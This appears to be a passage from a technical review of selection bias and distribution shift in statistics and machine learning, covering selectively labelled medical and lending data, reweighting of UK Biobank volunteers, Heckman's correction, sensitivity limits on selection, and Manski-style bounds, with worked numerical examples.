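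The real data came from the emergency department of an American hospital. Doctors catheterised patients in 2,437 visits and ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test in 65,854 others. Schubert and colleagues fine-tuned three large ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The AUROC in that group was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, the same models had an AUROC between 0.381 and 0.478 for major cardiac events in the next 30 days, and between 0.387 and 0.442 for deaths.

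The two groups differ in the outcome as well as in the patients, so selection does not account for all of the fall. A second experiment keeps the outcome fixed and varies what the model learned. The training data were ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing who had all undergone an invasive heart examination.

| What the model learned to detect | AUROC for that diagnosis in Chongqing | AUROC for cardiac events in untested American patients |
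|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without that ECG change (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, with no detectable muscle damage | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, the rate of cardiac events fell from 34.3% in the tenth with the lowest angina scores to 5.7% in the tenth with the highest. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to selective testing, since unstable angina often leaves the ECG normal. The angina model's training probably also contributed. Its negative examples included the heart attack patients, so it may have learned to score signs of a heart attack low. Even among the catheterised American patients, its AUROC for cardiac events was only 0.402. The study tested weighting only in simulation,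 because the real records do not contain everything that made doctors order the test.

Treatment can also leave outcomes unknown. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors withdrew life support or another organ failed. Experts reviewed these cases and estimated each patient's chance of recovery.

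A neural network trained only on the other 1,068 patients, of whom 68% recovered, gave the uncertain patients probabilities that differed from the experts' by 0.41 on average. Another version, trained to agree closely with the experts, differed by only 0.05. The two versions ranked patients with known outcomes equally well (AUROC 0.882 and 0.884), but the second version's probabilities for those patients were much less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.407 instead of 0.116. The experts' estimates are not ground truth either, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

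### When a model chooses its own training data

A lender that retrains its loan approval model on repayment results has labels only for applicants the model accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can produce very bad results, using an example in which every applicant would repay. The feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum, and accepts anyone whose score θx is at least zero.

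If the lender had outcomes for all applicants, the best θ would be 0, which accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with any positive θ, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives the 90% of applicants who were rejected a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay.

Selection here depends only on x, so covariate shift holds exactly, but overlap fails. The model is also badly misspecified because it cannot predict that both groups repay.

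The paper also simulates lending over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, starting from real credit-score distributions. Each decision changes the applicants' later scores, so the model changes the population. Valdrighi and colleagues compare each method with the model that retraining would reach if the lender saw every outcome. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further from that model than did a method that assumes a range of repayment rates for rejected applicants. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because a fixed threshold leaves no overlap.

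These repayments are simulated, so the experiment shows that the feedback can happen but not how much it costs actual lenders. Lenders can break the feedback by accepting a few applicants at random. Valdrighi and colleagues use a randomly accepted group to estimate how quickly repayment rates change with x, which cannot be estimated under a fixed threshold from the accepted applicants alone.

### Volunteers compared with a whole population

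Weighting does much better when researchers have recorded most of what drives participation. UK Biobank, a health study used in thousands of papers, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and only 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared 491,268 participants with 687,491 people from the 2011 census who matched the invited population in age and region. The census had a 95% response rate, so it is a good benchmark.

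They estimated each participant's probability of volunteering from ten characteristics that both sources record, including education, employment, housing and self-reported health. With all categories and pairwise interactions, the model had 4,820 candidate predictors.

| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
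| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Lives alone | 18.1% | 18.5% | 18.6% |

Associations between variables were biased too. Among the volunteers, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health, but in the census they were about five percentage points more likely. On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables and 78% in associations between numerical ones.

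These figures overstate how well the method works, because the weights were built from the same variables used in the comparison. When van Alten and colleagues left the two variables in each association out of the weights, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias. That result is a better guide to how weighting performs on variables the census lacks, though the test covered only social characteristics and general health. Weighting also raised the estimated ratio of death rates between inactive and very active people from 1.34 to 2.03, but the census has no figure to check which estimate is closer to the truth. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes similarly large changes in genetic correlations after weighting.

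Weighting greatly reduced precision. The effective sample size, calculated from the spread of the weights, was 200,810, or 41% of the participants. When calculated separately for each regression between numerical variables, it averaged 32%.

Norway's population registers allow researchers to compare study participants with the population person by person. Rayner, Hannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases*, studied 296,987 mothers who were probably invited to join a pregnancy study. Of these, 29% returned the first questionnaire and 12.5% returned one eight years later. To construct weights, they predicted participation from 221 variables on income, education, work and place of residence. They compared participants with the population on these variables and on others not used in the weights, such as psychiatric diagnoses and children's test scores.

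At the start of the study, participants differed from the population by 0.15 standard deviations on average. Weighting reduced this difference to 0.01 and the average error in associations from 0.08 to 0.02. The follow-up sample was harder to correct. Weights for taking part in the follow-up reduced the difference in means from 0.23 to 0.03, but the error in associations only from 0.07 to 0.04.

Many cohort studies have no data on people who never joined, so they can correct only for later dropout. In Norway, such dropout weights left the difference in means at 0.16 and the error in associations at 0.06. For example, the standardised coefficient for the relation between being born in Norway and household income was 0.46 in the population and −0.02 in the unweighted follow-up sample. Dropout weights raised it to 0.08, and weights based on the whole population raised it to 0.32. Rayner and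 colleagues caution that their weights may not correct for selection on clinical characteristics.

### Experiments repeated at many sites

Another check is to run the same experiment in several places and see whether the participants' characteristics explain the different results. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, did this with two large psychology projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, which together provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, they used all the data from one site and only the covariates (such as age, gender, education and political views) from the other to predict the second site's result. They could then check the prediction against the actual result.

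The analysis corrected for the covariates with a doubly robust estimator and with entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the covariate averages match. In both projects, 95% prediction intervals based on covariate shift contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time. These intervals sometimes did worse than intervals that assumed no shift, because the correction understated the remaining uncertainty. The corrected estimates were not reliably closer to the second site's result than the uncorrected ones.

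Earlier comparisons reached similar conclusions, with one partial exception. In welfare-to-work experiments, Lu and colleagues found that changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. The exception comes from another multi-site data set, where Kern and colleagues found that adjusting for covariates gave the right answer on average over the sites. This does not show that the correction worked at any particular site, because errors at individual sites can cancel in the average.

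Jin and colleagues measure how much of each difference the covariates account for. Let φ be the quantity whose average one wants, such as the outcome itself, and let φ_p(x) be its average at x in the source. Then

E_q[φ] − E_p[φ] = {E_q[φ_p(x)] − E_p[φ_p(x)]} + E_q[φ − φ_p(x)].

The term in braces is the change due to covariates, and the last term is the *conditional shift*, which is zero under covariate shift. In the patient study that over-represented healthy people, the disease rate was 0.22 in the sample, 0.25 after weighting on age and 0.40 in the population. Covariates therefore account for 0.03 of the change and conditional shift for 0.15.

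This comparison depends on how strongly the covariates predict the outcome. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the absolute value of the conditional part by the source standard deviation of φ − φ_p(x). For the covariates, they divide each difference in means by its source standard deviation, then take the root mean square over all covariates. In the patient study, the share of older people rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the source standard deviation of the age indicator is 0.4, so the covariate measure is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The conditional measure is 0.15/0.41 = 0.36. This reverses the order of the two parts, because the age mix differs a great deal but age barely predicts illness in that sample.

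On these standardised scales, the conditional shift between sites was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger. One can therefore use the visible shift to judge how large the invisible one might be. The resulting interval is

corrected estimate ± (covariate measure) × SD_p(φ − φ_p(x)).

For the patient study, this gives 0.25 ± 0.75 × 0.41, or 0 to 0.56 once we exclude negative rates. The interval contains the true rate of 0.40 but is very wide.

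In the replication projects, these intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on a worst-case conditional shift did too, but they were much wider. When the researchers instead estimated the ratio between the two shifts from other hypotheses tested at the same sites, coverage was close to 95%.

The two shifts need not be similar in size. The three versions of the patient study, for example, have identical inputs but different conditional shifts. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent disturbances change the frequencies of both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. With many uncorrelated covariates, the ratio of the two measures can then vary as much as a standard normal variable. In that case it would lie between −1 and 1 only 68% of the time, so the 95% coverage is a finding about these projects and does not follow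 from the model. The laboratories were also trying to copy one another, and Jin and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold if, say, one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

### Shifts in tabular data and hospitals

The covariate-shift assumption shows the same weakness in prediction tasks on tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets with more than 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in y given x were the most common kind. This need not contradict the small standardised conditional shifts in the psychology experiments, since a shift that is small on that scale can still account for most of a change in the result.

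*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies eight tasks on business records, such as predicting payment terms. It labels four as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of covariate shift and a change in y given x. It bases these labels on differences in inputs and label frequencies and on changes in accuracy. All of these can occur under covariate shift alone, so the even split is only rough.

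*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a more direct method, dividing the change in a model's loss in the same way as the change in φ. For the age rule in the healthy-heavy study, the change in the age mix raises the error by 15 percentage points and the change in disease rates lowers it by the same amount, so the rule is wrong for 30% of people in both the study and the population.

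This calculation needs target labels and overlap between the source and target inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in y given x is not well defined when source and target cover different inputs, because an input that never occurs in the source has no source distribution of y to compare with.

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading adaptation methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital deaths at hospitals outside the training data. The study used eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many American hospitals.

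## Selection models, bounds and sensitivity analysis

If selection depends on the outcome and nobody can collect outcomes from the people left out, a single corrected estimate requires an assumption about the selection process. Econometricians usually model that process in full. An analyst who does not trust such a model can instead report a range of estimates, either by assuming a limit on how strongly selection depends on the outcome or by assuming nothing about that dependence.

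### Heckman's correction

Heckman's two-stage correction starts from one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

y = βx + σε₁,

z = γx + ε₂.

The data include y only when z is above zero. The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, selection depends only on x. If ρ is positive, people whose outcomes are higher than x predicts are more likely to enter the data.

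The chance of selection at x is Φ(γx), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and φ is its density. Joint normality means that ε₁ equals ρε₂ plus independent noise. Selected people have ε₂ above −γx, and the average of a standard normal variable above that point is

Λ(γx) = φ(γx) / Φ(γx),

the *inverse Mills ratio*. The average outcome among selected people is therefore

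E(y|x, s=1) = βx + ρσ Λ(γx).

An ordinary regression on the selected people leaves out the last term, so Heckman described selection bias as omitted-variable bias. In the first stage, the analyst predicts selection from x for everyone and computes Λ for each selected person. In the second stage, the analyst regresses y on x and Λ among the selected people. The coefficient of Λ estimates ρσ, and βx alone gives the prediction for the target.

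Suppose the outcome is blood pressure, with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5. If the chance of selection is 0.8, Λ is 0.35 and the average among selected people is 1.75 points too high. If the chance is 0.2, Λ is 1.40 and the average is 7 points too high.

### A variable that affects only selection

Suppose 20% of older patients enrol in a study and their average blood pressure is 147. This one average cannot determine both the true mean and ρσ. Now suppose the researchers send reminder letters to a random half of the older patients, which raises enrolment in that half to 50%. A letter affects who enrols but not anyone's blood pressure. If the average among enrolled patients who got a letter is 144, we have two equations:

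147 = mean + 1.40ρσ,

144 = mean + 0.80ρσ.

They give ρσ = 5 and a true mean of 140.

This answer extrapolates from 50% enrolment to 100%, and the extrapolation depends on the assumption that ε₂ is normal. If ε₂ were uniform instead, the same two averages would imply a true mean of 139, and if it were exponential, 141.7. All three distributions fit the averages exactly. The choice among them would hardly matter if a letter persuaded nearly everyone to enrol.

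Without such a variable, the correction relies on the curvature of Λ to distinguish it from x. Copas (2022), in *Akaike Memorial Lecture 2020*, shows how little information this can provide. In the 1980s, doctors at a hospital assigned kidney patients to a new or an old form of dialysis. Among patients on the new treatment, those who entered the trial later spent fewer days in hospital. One model treats this trend as real and assumes the doctors' choices depended only on the date. Another assumes there was no trend, but that the doctors' choices were related to how long a patient would stay in hospital. In this second model, the selection faded as the new treatment became standard, which produced an apparent decline.

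The two models give almost identical curves. A combined model would have to separate the effect of the date from that of Λ, but Λ is nearly linear in the date over the relevant range, so the fit would be very unstable. Copas concludes that only knowledge of how the hospital assigned patients can settle the matter, and mentions the econometricians' advice to use different covariates in the two equations.

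### BiasCorr

Heckman's formula is for linear regression. William Greene extended the approach to other models, including logistic regression, by adding a normal noise term to the log-odds and letting it correlate with the noise in the selection equation. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, point out that in Greene's method, examples without labels contribute nothing to the gradient for the classifier's own coefficients.

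Their method, *BiasCorr*, trains one model to predict selection and another, on the labelled examples, to predict the label. It then gives each unlabelled example a predicted label, or *pseudolabel*, and a selection value s̄, which is the average predicted probability of selection among the unlabelled examples. The final classifier trains on all the examples with Greene's loss. Mai and colleagues prove that, if the selection model is accurate, this loss has less bias than Greene's when the unlabelled share of the data exceeds 1/(2 − s̄). With s̄ = 0.3, for example, the share has to exceed 59%. However, a loss with less bias does not always lead to a better classifier.

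The table gives test accuracy on three data sets. The tasks were to predict whether a person works for the government or a private employer, whether a borrower is a good credit risk, and whether a person uses benzodiazepines.

| Training | Employer | Credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels available | 86.6% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| Labelled examples only | 62.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Greene's method | 62.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
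| BiasCorr, pseudolabels from logistic regression | 70.1% | 71.6% | 69.2% |
| BiasCorr, pseudolabels from a neural network | 85.7% | 71.3% | 67.4% |

The large gain on the first data set depends on the neural network that supplies the pseudolabels. The comparison did not include that network on its own, so it is unclear how much the selection model contributed. Selection did not depend directly on the label in any of the experiments. The first data set kept labels only for people with more than 12 years of education, and the other two used similar rules based on recorded features. Given all the recorded features, this is selection on covariates without overlap.

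### Small departures from covariate shift

In the closing comments of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Hidetoshi Shimodaira writes that when selection bias has no specific structure, "we may have to give up unbiased estimation of model parameters". One can instead study how sensitive a conclusion is to departures from random selection. Shimodaira cites *Local sensitivity approximations for selectivity bias*, in which Copas and Eguchi (2001) start with a model where selection is ignorable, meaning that the analysis does not need to account for it. They then consider all models within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence of this model and bound how far the conclusions can move.

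A short calculation shows how this works for an average. If the target distribution of y at x lies within a small divergence κ of the source distribution, the average of y can differ by at most about

√(2κ) · SD_p(y|x).

In the healthy-heavy patient study, where ill older patients were less likely to enrol than healthy ones, the observed disease rate among older patients was 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.46. A κ of 0.01 allows the true rate to differ from the observed rate by about 0.065. The true rate was 0.6, which corresponds to a κ of 0.19. That is no longer a small departure, but the formula still gives a difference of 0.28, close to the actual 0.3. However, few people can judge whether a divergence of 0.01 or 0.19 is plausible for their data.

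### A limit on the selection ratio

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, use a limit that is easier to interpret. They assume that

1/Γ ≤ P(s=1|x, y) / P(s=1|x) ≤ Γ

for some number Γ of at least 1. Knowing the outcome can then change a person's chance of selection by at most a factor of Γ, while x can affect it as strongly as it likes. Γ = 1 is covariate shift. Among older patients in the healthy-heavy study, the ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the ill and 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 for the healthy, so the smallest Γ that covers the study is 2.

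By Bayes' rule, the assumption means that q(y|x)/p(y|x) also lies between 1/Γ and Γ. Sahoo and colleagues look for the predictor with the lowest risk under the worst such target. At each x, the worst case gives weight Γ to the outcomes with the largest losses and 1/Γ to the rest. The weights have to average 1, so the larger weight goes to a share 1/(Γ+1) of the outcomes. With Γ = 3, for instance, the worst quarter gets a weight of 3 and the remainder a weight of 1/3. The worst-case risk at x is therefore

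(1/Γ) × (average loss) + (1 − 1/Γ) × (average of the worst 1/(Γ+1) of losses).

Sorting the losses at every x is impractical, but a result by Rockafellar and Uryasev turns the second average into a minimisation over a threshold a(x). This leads to the loss

ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(ℓ − a(x), 0),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss ℓ(h(x), y). One neural network can represent h and another a, and the two train together on the source data. At the optimum, a(x) separates the worst losses at x from the rest.

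If h is flexible enough to minimise the worst case separately at each x, fitting it requires no information about the target inputs. Fitting a restricted model also requires weighting by the density ratio, as under covariate shift.

### What the worst case does to predictions

Suppose the model predicts a disease rate for each age group in the healthy-heavy study, and the loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). With Γ = 2, the true rate may lie between 0.10 and 0.40 for younger patients and between 0.15 and 0.60 for older ones. The worst-case method predicts the value in each range closest to 0.5, because a prediction of 0.5 has the same expected loss whatever the true rate is. It therefore predicts 0.40 for younger patients and 0.50 for older ones, while the true rates are 0.2 and 0.6.

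| Γ | Prediction, younger | Prediction, older | Mean squared distance from the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 2.5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

A moderate Γ helps because it corrects the older group's rate more than it distorts the younger group's, which was already right. A Γ of 2.5 is worse than no correction.

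Sahoo and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey data. They trained models to predict a score for anxiety and depression on 2021 responses to an online US survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, then tested the models on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. As Γ increased, the loss on the online survey rose, while the loss on the telephone survey fell and then rose. Weighting by the density ratio slightly lowered the linear model's loss but made little difference to the neural network's. The telephone survey is an imperfect target, since more than half the people contacted did not respond and the researchers had to convert its mental health question into the score.

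Another test used hospital records to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, with the training data resampled so that selection depended on length of stay. A larger Γ again increased the error on the biased data and reduced it on the original population.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried limiting P(s=1|x, y)/P(s=1) instead, so that the same limit also covers selection on x. The healthy-heavy study would then need a Γ of 5, because ill older patients enrol with probability 0.1 and the overall rate is 0.5. This version did worse in both tests. They suggest that its worst case puts extra weight on examples that no model can predict well, which does little to improve the predictions.

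### Choosing Γ

The selected data contain no information about Γ, but an analyst can compare it with the effect of recorded variables. Age changes the chance of enrolment from 0.5 overall to 0.8 or 0.2, a factor of at most 2.5. An analyst who believes that illness matters no more than age might set Γ to 2.5. In *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, Andrews and Oster (2017) develop a related benchmark, using the correction for observed variables to judge how large the bias from unobserved ones might be. Such comparisons depend on which variables the researchers recorded.

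In this study, a Γ of 2.5 covers the true selection and so gives a valid range for the disease rate, but the table shows that it is too large for training. The Γ needed for a valid range can therefore differ from the Γ that gives the best predictions.

One can also report the Γ at which a conclusion changes. The best guess for an older patient in the study is "healthy", but this could be wrong once Γ exceeds 1.67, because the highest possible disease rate then passes 0.5. A reader can then judge whether illness could plausibly affect enrolment that much. With a small labelled sample from the target, one can choose the Γ with the lowest loss on that sample.

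### Bounds without assumptions

Charles Manski's bounds make no assumption about selection. The disease rate at x is an average over selected and unselected people:

P(ill|x) = P(ill|x, s=1) π(x) + P(ill|x, s=0) (1 − π(x)),

where π(x) = P(s=1|x). The only unknown on the right is the rate among unselected people, which lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to these extremes gives

P(ill|x, s=1) π(x) ≤ P(ill|x) ≤ P(ill|x, s=1) π(x) + 1 − π(x).

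| Healthy-heavy study | Observed rate | Share selected | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Older | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Everyone | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The true overall rate of 0.40 lies inside the range. The range is 0.50 wide, which equals the share of the population outside the study. A larger sample with the same selection rates would not narrow it. The data are compatible with every value in the range, so only other data or an assumption can narrow it. For example, adding the limit Γ = 2 narrows it to between 0.155 and 0.48.

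The method needs an outcome with known limits. For blood pressure between 80 and 200, the width of the bounds on the mean would be 120 times the share of people who were not selected. The mean of an outcome without limits, such as income, has no such bounds, because a few extreme values among the unselected people could move the mean arbitrarily far.

### When a prediction is certain

Hein's condition for a safe prediction, |η_p| ≥ (1 − π)/π, holds where both of these bounds are on the same side of one half. Since |η_p| cannot exceed 1, the condition is useful only where more than half the people at x enter the data. The observed disease rate must be at most 0.17 or at least 0.83 when π = 0.6, and at most 0.44 or at least 0.56 when π = 0.9. Hein's chapter in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues prints the requirement on π backwards, as π below one half, although its proof implies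 the opposite.

Hein also points out that applying the condition requires the overall selection rate as well as the distribution of x in the target. A study that enrols 5% of the population with the same age mix would have the same importance weights, 0.625 and 2.5, but selection rates of only 0.08 and 0.02, so no prediction would be certain.

### Comparing two classifiers

The same bounds apply to a classifier's error rate. In the healthy-heavy study, the age rule, which predicts "ill" for older patients only, has an error rate between 0.15 and 0.65. Predicting "ill" for everyone has an error rate between 0.39 and 0.89. The age rule is certainly better, even though these ranges overlap. The two classifiers differ only on younger patients, at most 36% of whom are ill, so the age rule's error rate is lower by at least 0.14 whatever the missing outcomes are. The ranges overlap because the age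 rule's highest error rate and the other classifier's lowest are calculated with different values for the missing outcomes.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) apply this principle to fairness as well as accuracy in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. In their October 2026 draft, they evaluate an algorithm on two groups by its error rate in each group and the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. Missing outcomes affect only the error rates, because the decisions are known. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no other algorithm improves one of these three measures without worsening another.

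Without restricting selection, the paper gives a test of whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier for some set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This matters in discrimination law, where a dispute can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. If selection depends only on covariates and overlap holds, the frontier can be estimated using inverse selection probabilities as weights. Applications to real data are still in preparation.

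### Bounds from partial population data

An analyst often knows something about selection, even if not enough to correct for it. The upper bound for medical prediction models by Liu and colleagues divides the variables behind selection into u, such as age, whose distribution in the population is known, and v, such as frailty, which only the study records in full. Given u and v together, selection must not depend on x or y. The bound is

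R(h; q) ≤ E_p[w(u) · (maxᵥ p(x, y|u, v) / p(x, y|u)) · ℓ(h(x), y)], with w(u) = q(u)/p(u).

The weight w(u) corrects the distribution of u. The next factor accounts for the unknown mix of v in the population. The target probability of a pair (x, y) given u is an average over the values of v, so it cannot exceed the largest probability in that average.

In the version of the patient study where frailty drives selection among older patients, 70% of the frail older patients and 20% of the non-frail ones are ill. If a classifier predicts "healthy" for everyone, its error rate is at most 0.2 among younger patients, at most 0.7 among older ones, and at most 0.45 overall. The true overall error rate is 0.40. Weighting on age alone would give an estimate of 0.25, and the upper bound without assumptions is 0.61.

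The bound is looser for the age rule, at 0.50 compared with a true error rate of 0.30. It can also exceed the risk in every possible population, because it takes the maximum separately for each outcome. For older patients, it simultaneously allows up to 70% to be ill and up to 80% to be healthy.

The analyst also has to find the variables in v. Liu and colleagues fit selection probabilities that reproduce known population means and variances, and keep the variables that clearly contribute. They report that the bound was close to the actual loss in tests on synthetic data, records from the All of Us research programme and hospital records. But the search can only find recorded variables, and it excludes the outcome itself. If patients enrol because they are ill, and no recorded variable accounts for this, the true risk can exceed the bound.
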